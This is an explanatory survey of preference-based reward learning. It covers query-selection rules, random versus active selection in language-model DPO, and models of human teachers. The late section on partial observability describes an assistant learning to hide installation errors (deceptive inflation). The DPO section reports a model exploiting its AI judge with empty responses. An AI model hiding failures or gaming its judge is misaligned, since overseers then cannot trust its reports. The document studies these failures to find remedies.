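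If each model only votes for A or B, and a share p votes for A, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when the vote splits evenly. Votes don't record how confident each model is, so two models that predict 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote as completely as two that predict 0.95 and 0.05. Christiano and colleagues used three networks and called the method a crude approximation to the value of a query.

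*Entropy sampling* needs only one model and picks the pairs with the highest h(p), those whose answer the model finds hardest to predict.

*Volume removal* treats each answer as cutting weight from the reward models that didn't predict it. If the teacher answers A, model i keeps a share p_i of its weight, so the models lose 1 − p̄ on average. If the teacher answers B, they lose p̄. Weighting the two losses by the chance of each answer gives the score:

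$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\,\bar p = 2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

*Expected information gain* measures how much the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about which reward model is right. Bıyık and colleagues write it as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h(p_i)$$

The term h(p̄) is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The sum is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true reward, because the teacher might find the choice difficult. A pair scores highly when the learner can't predict the answer but the teacher can give it confidently. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a learner applying this rule greedily gets at least 95% of the information in the best possible series of questions if it asks about three times as many. This assumes that the pool is finite and sampling errors are negligible.

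*Coverage* ignores the predictions and spreads the queries out. It represents each pair by the states in its two segments, and looks for a set S of N queries such that no candidate in the pool G is far from the nearest one chosen:

$$\min_{S \subseteq G,\ |S| = N}\ \max_{x \in G}\ \min_{c \in S} \lVert x - c \rVert$$

A hybrid rule first shortlists uncertain pairs and then applies coverage to the shortlist.

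### Two reward models and four questions

In a variant of the rug example, suppose the learner has two equally likely reward models, one in which the rug matters and one in which only speed does. The table gives each model's probability that the teacher will choose the first option, and the resulting scores.

| Question | Rug model | Speed model | Entropy of the average (bits) | Volume removal | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
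|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the rug, or over it? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Around it on the left, or on the right? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| A slightly longer path, or one that clips a corner? | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Reach the goal, or never reach it? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both "around or over" and "left or right", so entropy and volume removal score the two questions equally. But whichever way the teacher answers "around or over", one model's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The learner's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.29, a gain of 0.71 bits. The answer to "left or right" leaves both models at 0.5, because each model gave the two answers equal probability.

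When a single network predicts 0.5, the prediction doesn't show whether the learner has too little data to predict the teacher's preference or has learned that the teacher has no preference. More data can remove only the first kind of uncertainty. Disagreement and information gain both distinguish the two cases, but computing either requires several reward models.

### Questions that people can answer

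Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal, then a popular rule in robotics, gives its maximum score to questions whose options are identical, an extreme case of the "left or right" problem. The rule had worked in practice only because the optimisation tended to stop at more useful questions before it found one of these.

Those questions could still be hard to answer. If a person's preferred robot speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal splits the range in half by asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1. A perfect judge's answer would rule out half the possibilities, but a real person can barely see the difference. Information gain accounts for this without a separate term for difficulty, because a question scores lower when the person is expected to be unsure of the answer.

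In simulations with 100 randomly drawn reward functions, the learner learned faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. Much of the advantage therefore came from avoiding the unusually hard questions that volume removal selects.

Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules on people, 15 with two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm on a mobile base. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to those questions. A larger follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020),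 again found that learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal.

The learner can also let people say that two options are about equal. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues use, a threshold δ sets how large a difference has to be before the person notices it:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta + R(B) - R(A)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

With δ = 1, the person calls two equally good options equal 46% of the time, and two options whose returns differ by 3 only 10% of the time. Allowing the person to answer "equal" reduced wrong answers in the simulations under both rules.

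The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop. If a query Q has a penalty c(Q), such as the time it takes to answer, the learner picks the query with the highest I(Q) − c(Q) and stops when even the highest value is negative. Stopping then is optimal because a question can't become more informative, on average, after the learner has received other answers, so no series of questions is worth asking if no single question is.

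All these calculations depend on a model of how people choose. A learner that overestimates the teacher's reliability will underestimate how hard a question is.

### Evidence from control tasks

Christiano and colleagues compared choosing queries by disagreement with choosing them at random. A simulated teacher answered the queries, always preferring the segment with the higher ground-truth reward. Each method got 700 comparisons on simulated robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari games. Choosing by disagreement didn't help consistently, and on some tasks it made performance worse.

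Lee and colleagues found a clearer benefit in their B-Pref benchmark. They compared six rules on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, running each rule ten times with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. The agent trained with PEBBLE, which explores without reward before the first query so that the early segments differ. Disagreement and entropy did better than random sampling. Coverage did no better than random and took longer to compute, and adding it to an uncertainty rule didn't help.

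This comparison covers one task, and Lee and colleagues caution that the effects of design choices vary with the task. They also found that when a simulated teacher could call two segments equal, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules and still led to higher returns. This seems to conflict with the case for easy questions.

The difference may come from the simulated teacher, which measures both returns exactly, so a tie is reliable evidence that they are close. A person who can't tell 4.9 from 5.1 metres per second gives a much less reliable answer, especially if they have to pick one. A benchmark with an exact teacher can therefore make hard questions look more useful than they would be with people.

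### Clip length and timing

The usefulness of a query also depends on the length of its clips. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the learner more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers chose the shortest clips in that range, which lasted one to two seconds and took people three to five seconds to judge on average. With single frames instead of clips, the learner would have needed many more comparisons to do as well on the robot tasks.

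Earlier methods had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues asked about short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many answers in less than ten times as much human time. Lee and colleagues fixed the clip length at 50 time steps for walking tasks and 25 for robot-arm tasks, so their results don't show which length is best.

The learner must also decide when to ask. Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of queries. The first spread them evenly over training. The second started with twice as many per session as the first, then reduced the number roughly in proportion to T/(t + T), where t is the current time step and T is the episode length. The third started with half as many as the first and increased the number over time. The two varying schedules brought no large gain on most tasks.

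Continuing to ask questions throughout training matters much more than how often the learner asks them. In the same experiments that tested random queries, Christiano and colleagues found that performance was poor when every comparison came from the start of training, as with the endless Pong rallies. The evidence gives little reason to tune the exact rate.

### Choosing the form of feedback

A learner that accepts several forms of feedback also has to choose which form to ask for, and the most informative form isn't always the best use of someone's time. For example, if a demonstration gave 2 bits of information in a minute and a comparison gave 0.3 bits in four seconds, the comparison would give more than twice as much information per second.

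*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method for choosing a robot's questions as it learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way to a goal. The robot groups similar situations and asks more about the groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks a form of feedback, such as approval, correction, ranking or demonstration, based on how much it has learned from each form so far, how likely the person is to answer in that form, and how much effort the answer takes. A bonus for rarely used forms keeps the robot from settling on one too early.

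On four simulated tasks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, which included always choosing the least demanding form of feedback and always choosing the form the person was most likely to provide. Corrections alone taught the robot quickly, but the person had to watch it constantly. The best order also varied by task, with demonstrations working better before corrections when the robot pushed a box and after them when it had to avoid vases.

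The experiments assumed that feedback was immediate and accurate, and that the robot already knew the cost of each form of feedback and the chance of getting an answer. A real system would have to estimate both from the people it works with.

### Questions written by a language model

All the rules so far choose from a pool of existing behaviour. A language model can instead write new questions, including ones about general principles that no single example would settle. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) call this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 the conversation so far and told it to ask informative questions that were easy to answer. Each question was a made-up example for the person to label, a yes-or-no question, or an open question such as what the person does in their free time and why.

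GATE chooses its next question without an acquisition formula. After the conversation, GPT-4 reads the transcript and, without fitting a reward function, predicts how the person would judge new cases.

Li and colleagues tested it with 388 people in three areas: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent five minutes with one method and then judged a set of new cases. The score was the change in the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answers, measured from its predictions with no information about the person.

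Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. GATE's predictions were better than those based on the descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the descriptions in all three areas, although the difference on moral questions wasn't statistically significant. For articles, GATE also did significantly better than asking people to label existing examples, whether those were chosen at random or spread across topics. People generally found GATE no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

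Questions can help because people don't always know their own rules until they see a case that tests them. In the email task, one person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

A language model that can ask good questions may still fail to pick the most informative one. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) tested this with OPEN, a method that keeps an explicit estimate of the person's preferences and chooses pairwise questions based on the uncertainty in that estimate. OPEN's questions led to better predictions than pairwise questions that a language model chose by itself. When a language model made the predictions, free-form questions worked much better than pairwise ones, but OPEN couldn't use the answers to free-form questions. The paper left combining such questions with an explicit measure of uncertainty to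 later work.

### Random selection in language-model training

The strongest evidence against elaborate acquisition rules comes from language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares active and random selection in online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons of its own responses. The active rule first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, as measured by entropy. From the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities.

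Oh and colleagues used four models with up to 7 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. AI judges, ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, supplied the preferences. They ran each setting three times, with 625 training steps and 64 examples per batch in every run.

They measured the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's response after this training to its response before. Across 27 combinations of data, judge and model, random selection had the higher average in 17 and active selection in 10. Many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. But with judges from the GPT-5 family, random selection was ahead in all six combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5 as judge, the win rates were 0.547 for random selection and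 0.490 for active selection.

Active selection also made each cycle of choosing queries and updating the model take about 20 times as long (181 seconds instead of 9), because the rule has to generate and score many extra responses.

Its clearest advantage was stability. In some runs, the model learned to exploit the judge and its performance deteriorated. In one Gemma-2B run, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the win rate had risen above 0.70. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. In harmlessness training with Gemma-2B, average accuracy changed as follows:

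| Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B, a safety reward model | −9.55 points | +0.06 points |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | −12.35 points | −0.39 points |

Some runs with random selection collapsed and others didn't, so the averages don't show how much the runs differed. These collapses also explain most of active selection's wins. In all five combinations where active selection's win rate was more than 0.05 higher, the random runs varied widely.

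The protection did not hold in every setting. On the general instructions, with a stronger reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods. With the weak judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 points under active selection and gained 1.11 under random selection. Three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often either method prevents a collapse.

### A rule built for preferences

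Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that many existing rules reduce the wrong uncertainty. To predict a preference, a learner only needs to know which response has the higher reward, so it can stop asking about a pair once it is confident which is higher, even if it doesn't know by how much.

For each pair, their method estimates the difference in reward, Δ̂, and the half-width D of a confidence interval around it. It then asks about the pair with the highest value of

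$$D - |\hat\Delta|$$

The score is positive only when the interval includes zero. An estimate of 0 ± 3 scores 3. An estimate of 6 ± 5 scores −1, because the whole interval lies above zero and the answer is already clear.

This rule favours estimated near-ties, but unlike volume removal, it avoids questions that are hard because every plausible reward model predicts a tie. Those questions, such as "left or right", have narrow intervals and low scores. An estimate of 0 ± 0.1, for example, scores only 0.1. An interval from −3 to 3, as in "around or over", includes models that predict 0.05 and others that predict 0.95.

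Zhao and Jun also show how many queries a rule can waste if it uses only the width of the interval. In their example, the learner has to learn d separate preferences, all of them clear except one, which has a small reward difference ε. A width-based rule spreads its queries almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 preferences and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

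They tested the rule on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless responses. They kept a small language model fixed, trained only a linear reward function on top of it, and requested labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward function predicted held-out preferences more accurately with their rule than with random selection or any of four other active rules. Choosing the pairs closest to a tie gave slow progress at first but caught up later. A rule that didn't use the labels already collected fell behind after a good start.

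In a further test, each reward function picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. The new rule did better than all five alternatives, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

### What could reconcile the results

The two 2026 studies tested nearly opposite ideas of a useful pair. Zhao and Jun choose pairs whose order is in doubt. The second stage of the rule that Oh and colleagues tested chooses pairs with the largest predicted difference, for which the model already predicts the answer with confidence. Such pairs resemble the question "reach the goal, or never reach it" in the table of four questions, which has an information gain of zero. The result from Oh and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against the rule they tested, but weak evidence against information gain or Zhao and Jun's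 rule.

Zhao and Jun measured the accuracy of the reward function. A more accurate reward function doesn't guarantee a better language model after training, and they leave that link as an open question. Oh and colleagues measured the trained model, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

Oh and colleagues suggest another explanation, that modern language models already know so much that almost any pair of their responses is useful. This fits exploratory tests by Li and colleagues, in which random, uncertainty-based and diverse selection did about equally well when GPT-4 made the predictions and simulated people answered. The walking robot, by contrast, began with an untrained reward network, so it may have learned less from random pairs. But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and Jun also built on a pretrained language model and still found a benefit.

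The price of an answer also matters. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost $25. They concluded that further savings in human time were already becoming less valuable. An AI judge can answer far more cheaply, so a twentyfold overhead is hard to justify. If a doctor has to check each response, saving even one question could be worth three extra minutes of computing.

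A direct test would be to train the same language models on the same number of human answers, choosing the questions by information gain, by Zhao and Jun's rule, or at random.

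## What do the methods assume about the person, and what if they are wrong?

The learner relies on a model of the teacher both when it chooses a question and when it interprets the answer. The usual model makes five assumptions:

- The teacher compares two segments by adding up the rewards within each.
- A single β, often 1, describes how reliably the teacher answers, whatever the question or feedback form.
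- The teacher sees everything that affects the reward.
- All the answers reflect one stable reward function, whoever gives them and whenever they give them.
- The answers are independent once the reward is fixed, so an error in one says nothing about errors in the others.

Real people break all five assumptions to some degree. A rater who misreads the instructions, for example, may repeat the same mistake a hundred times, and the learner will count it as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. A mismatch between the assumed teacher and the real one is called *misspecification*.

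### Return or regret

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and every step has a reward of −1. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a return of −2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the teacher is equally likely to choose either, although most people would choose the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar pair to argue for a different model of choice. They call the usual quantity *partial return*, because it leaves out whatever happens after the segment ends. Their alternative is *regret*, the return that a segment gives up compared with acting optimally. When every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment σ from state s₀ to state s_n is

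$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_n)\right]$$

where V*(s) is the highest return available from state s. The robot starts with V* = −5. After two steps towards the goal, three steps remain, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away, seven remain, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The choice formula keeps its shape, with lower regret in place of higher return:

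$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

This gives the segment towards the goal a probability of 0.98.

When outcomes are partly random, Knox and colleagues instead add up V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, where Q* is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Regret then measures how good the decisions were, regardless of luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it still has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

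To test whether regret or partial return better describes people's preferences, researchers taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a grid. The workers learned that they would gain $50 for reaching the destination, for example, and lose $50 for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of short driving segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 workers. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answers people gave. Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but neither model predicted them well.

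The rewards fitted under each model also led to different policies. Both models always produced near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but regret did so more often with between 18 and 90. The comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help it. Without those data, the policy it produced was worse than random driving.

The human evidence comes from one task with a known reward. Regret also assumes that the teacher can recognise optimal behaviour, and Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true of teachers who lack expertise. Other evidence shows that return alone doesn't explain people's answers, but it doesn't favour regret in particular. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, which could also mean that they cared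 about things the task's reward left out.

Regret is harder to use than partial return because V* depends on the reward the learner is trying to find. In principle, the learner has to solve a new planning problem each time its estimate of the reward changes. Knox and colleagues avoid this with an approximation based on policies computed in advance. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), partial return remains appealing because it is simpler and so much research builds on it. That paper's remedy is to influence people to answer as the model assumes, rather than to change the model to fit people.

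Another option is to compare whole trajectories. Partial return and regret give the same predictions if both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and actions have deterministic outcomes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories so that its simulated answers resemble human judgements more closely. However, this makes it harder for the learner to work out which steps made a trajectory better.

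*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but the learner assumes they answer by partial return. The learner mistakes the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, for the reward. In the robot example, each step towards the goal would get 0 and each step away −2, although the true reward is −1 for both. An agent trained on these numbers would still head for the goal, but if a wall later blocked the direct route, the learned reward would keep penalising the detour.

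### What unlimited answers leave open

Even if the model of the teacher is correct, the teacher's answers may not determine the reward. Knox and colleagues call a model of choice *identifiable* if unlimited answers from it always determine which policies are optimal. They proved that the regret model has this property and that the partial return model can lack it in three situations.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when a task can end early. In the robot example, adding 2 changes the reward from −1 per step to +1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons of equal-length segments don't reveal this change. If every episode has the same fixed length, the added constant doesn't affect the best policy.

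Partial return can also fail when the teacher never makes mistakes. Suppose a safe option is worth 0, and a gamble has equal chances of a win and a loss worth −10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and the agent should take it. If the win is worth 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the agent should not. An error-free teacher who judges outcomes prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss in both cases, so these preferences can't show whether the agent should gamble. A teacher who errs in the way the Boltzmann formula predicts gives more information, because the frequency of errors shows how much the options differ in value.

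In the remaining case, each segment is a single step, as is usual for language models. Comparisons of such segments contain no information about the discount factor, and a different discount factor can change which policy is best.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study the problem more generally. For each form of feedback, they work out which changes to the reward would leave unlimited answers the same. Such an ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the answers lead to the same optimal policies. The best-known harmless change is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds the change in that number to the reward:

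$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

On a two-step path with rewards of −1 each and γ = 1, setting Φ to 5 at the midpoint and 0 at both ends changes the rewards to +4 and −6, which still add up to −2. The changes also cancel along every other path between the two ends, so the best path stays the best.

The table brings together the main ambiguities from both papers.

| Change to the reward | Feedback that can't detect it | Effect on the best policy |
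|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by a positive number | Error-free comparisons | None |
| Potential shaping | Demonstrations; comparisons of whole trajectories | None |
| Add a constant to every reward | Comparisons of equal-length segments | None with fixed-length episodes; can reverse the goal if episodes can end early |
| Stretch the gaps between rewards but keep their order | Error-free comparisons, in some environments | Can change it when outcomes are random |
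| Move reward between possible outcomes of one action, keeping the average | Demonstrations | None until the odds of those outcomes change |

Skalse and colleagues conclude that for most forms of feedback, the ambiguity does no harm if the agent will work in the environment where it learned. Error-free comparisons are the main exception. The ambiguity is riskier in a new environment. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, worth 0 and 10. Demonstrations can't distinguish this from two outcomes worth 5 each. If the probability of the worse outcome rises to 90%, the action's true value falls to 1, but a reward function that assigns 5 to each outcome still values it at 5. They prove that demonstrations can leave an action's reward essentially unconstrained once its outcome probabilities change, at least when the reward can depend on the outcome.

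### Separating wants from mistakes

All these results assume that the learner knows how the person turns wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which includes everything rational and irrational in how the person acts on R. The learner observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

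Any reward can explain any policy, given some assumption about how the person plans. Someone who always walks around a rug may want to protect it and plan well, or may want to ruin it and be consistently wrong about how. Watching them in more rooms doesn't help, because both explanations can predict the same behaviour everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it in a sensible pair (p, R) leaves the behaviour the same and the program hardly any longer. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all, for instance that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that they value each action they take for its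 own sake. They also argue, less formally, that any explanation people would accept is more complex than these, because it has to specify human biases in detail.

Their solution is to add what they call *normative assumptions* about what people want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these, but people seem to share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else was trying to do. The Boltzmann formula with a positive β is one such assumption. It excludes the person who wants to ruin the rug and always fails, which the feedback alone could not do. Methods that learn from feedback can therefore work in practice despite the theorem, but evidence for their assumptions has to come from outside that feedback.

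### How much a wrong model costs

Every model of people is somewhat wrong, and even a small mismatch can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed one but whose true reward is far from the estimate. The construction is contrived because the demonstrator's bias has to fall on exactly the actions that appear in the data.

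Under a further condition, the error stays in proportion to the mismatch:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{true}} \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{assumed}}\right)\right]$$

Here θ and θ̂ are the parameters of the true and the inferred reward, and D_KL measures how much the person's real choice probabilities differ from the assumed ones, averaged over the states the person visits. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if increasing a reward parameter makes an action less appealing, increasing it further never makes the action more appealing again. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Hong and colleagues show that the condition can fail even in a simple navigation task.

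The experiments support the more hopeful result. In small grids, the simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In each case, small mismatches between the demonstrators' assumed and actual behavior led to small errors in the inferred reward.

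Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gradually changed the learner's model of the pilot from a near-optimal policy to this imitation. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model became more like the human players. However, the only unknown in this reward was the position of the landing pad, and the feedback consisted of demonstrations, so the result may not carry over to a neural reward model trained on comparisons.

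An error proportional to the mismatch can still be large. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated several kinds of irrational demonstrator and compared a learner that knew the kind of irrationality with one that assumed Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may head for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

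Most attempts to correct for such biases still treat the person's way of acting as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead models someone who is still learning the task, without assuming they are already close to optimal. This suits people who are new to a robot's controls, because their early demonstrations reflect their inexperience more than what they want.

### Fitting β to each form of feedback

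A simpler correction is to keep the Boltzmann formula and estimate β from data. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, do this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. In a calibration phase, they tell the person which reward to pursue, observe the answers, and choose the β that makes those answers most likely. Because the reward is known, any departure from the best answer must come from the person's errors. This is one way to get the outside evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows is necessary, if people make similar errors when they pursue their own goals.

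Setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. Suppose a learner starts with even odds between the true reward, under which two options differ by 2, and its exact opposite. The table shows the probability the learner gives to the true reward after one answer.

| Assumed β | After a correct answer | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

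A low β only leaves the learner less sure than it could be, but a high β makes it almost rule out the true reward after a single mistaken answer. Ghosal and colleagues proved that the probability a learner assigns to a mistaken answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β grows. They also proved that when the answers contain no errors, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β. They recommend guessing a low β when a good estimate isn't available.

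The simulated grid tasks used four known rewards for calibration, with five answers each. The fitted β worked much better than the default of 1 when the simulated person was very noisy, and almost as well as the true β. Fitting also helped with some systematic biases, including short-sightedness, but not with optimism, where the person overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting helped, the learner often did much worse than one with a correct model of the bias, because β allows only for random slips.

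Reliability also affects which form of feedback is most useful. In the rug example, with β = 1, a demonstration gave more information than a single comparison. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative when people are highly reliable, but that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are very noisy. A noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of trajectories, many of which reveal little about the reward. A comparison limits the person to two options, which the learner has chosen because the difference between them matters.

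A test of the approach on seven people used slippery controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the learner chose which type of feedback to request, because a wrong β then affects both the choice of question and the interpretation of the answer. The sample was small, and it is hard to get people to adopt a given reward in tasks more realistic than a coloured grid.

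### A teacher who sees only part of what happened

The methods so far correct for how people choose, but people can also be wrong about what they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. In a simplified version with invented numbers, when the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 25% chance that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, and a 75% chance that the assistant never tried to install the software.

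| What happened | True return | Log | Return as the user judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | 6 | Success | 6 |
| It failed and the error was visible | −2 | Error | −2 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | −4 | Silent | −1 |
| The assistant never tried | 0 | Silent | −1 |

If the installation works half the time, leaving errors visible has an average return of 2 and hiding them has an average return of 1. But the user's comparisons lead the learner to estimate 2 for leaving errors visible and 2.5 for hiding them, so training favours hiding them, even though the user wants honest logs and never misreads the log. In this example, training stops favouring hidden errors only if the user thinks a silent log is more likely than not to mean a hidden failure.

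Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy looks better than the truly optimal one and makes the person overestimate it more. They also define an opposite failure, *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real return to stop the person from underestimating it. For example, an assistant might produce long logs the user doesn't want, because a silent log would make the user suspect it had skipped the work. They proved that if the log depends only on what happened, any suboptimal policy that the learner prefers to the truly optimal ones after training on unlimited comparisons must show at least one of these failures. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

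One remedy is to include the person's beliefs in the model of choice. The learner then treats a preference for a silent log as a judgement about everything the person thinks might have happened. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the optimal policy, while training that modelled the person's beliefs correctly found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the answers had not fully determined the returns.

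That ambiguity can remain even when the learner knows exactly what the person believes. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from the person's comparisons. A reward that strongly favours hiding errors can then fit every answer the person gives. Without this ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated returns.

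The learner would still have to find out what people believe about things they can't see, which is difficult in a complex environment. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many judgements of partial records, which take little effort, with a few judgements of full records, which take more, or letting the person question the AI system about what happened. The second idea requires a way to get truthful answers from the system.

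### When pooled answers hide disagreement

Developers usually train one reward model on answers from many people, without telling it who gave each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, including the person's identity, their mood and the criterion they had in mind.

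Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users come from richer families and find information about grants for low-income students slightly annoying, with a value of −1, while the other 20% value it at 20. The average value is 3.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But comparisons record only which response each person prefers, not how strongly. Since 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, a Bradley-Terry model trained on them gives the response without it a reward that is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher.

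Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with unlimited data on every pair, the fitted model ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons alone. The two rankings agree when hidden context affects every option in the same random way. Weighting people by the strength of their preferences can give great influence to a few people with extreme views. Borda count also gives people who want to shift the result a reason to misreport their preferences.

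Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, has the model estimate a range of values for each response. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss when someone prefers A to B is

$$-\ln \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that people, or the criteria they apply, disagree about the response. The overall measure r² is the share of variation in value that the responses themselves explain, and a low r² points to hidden context.

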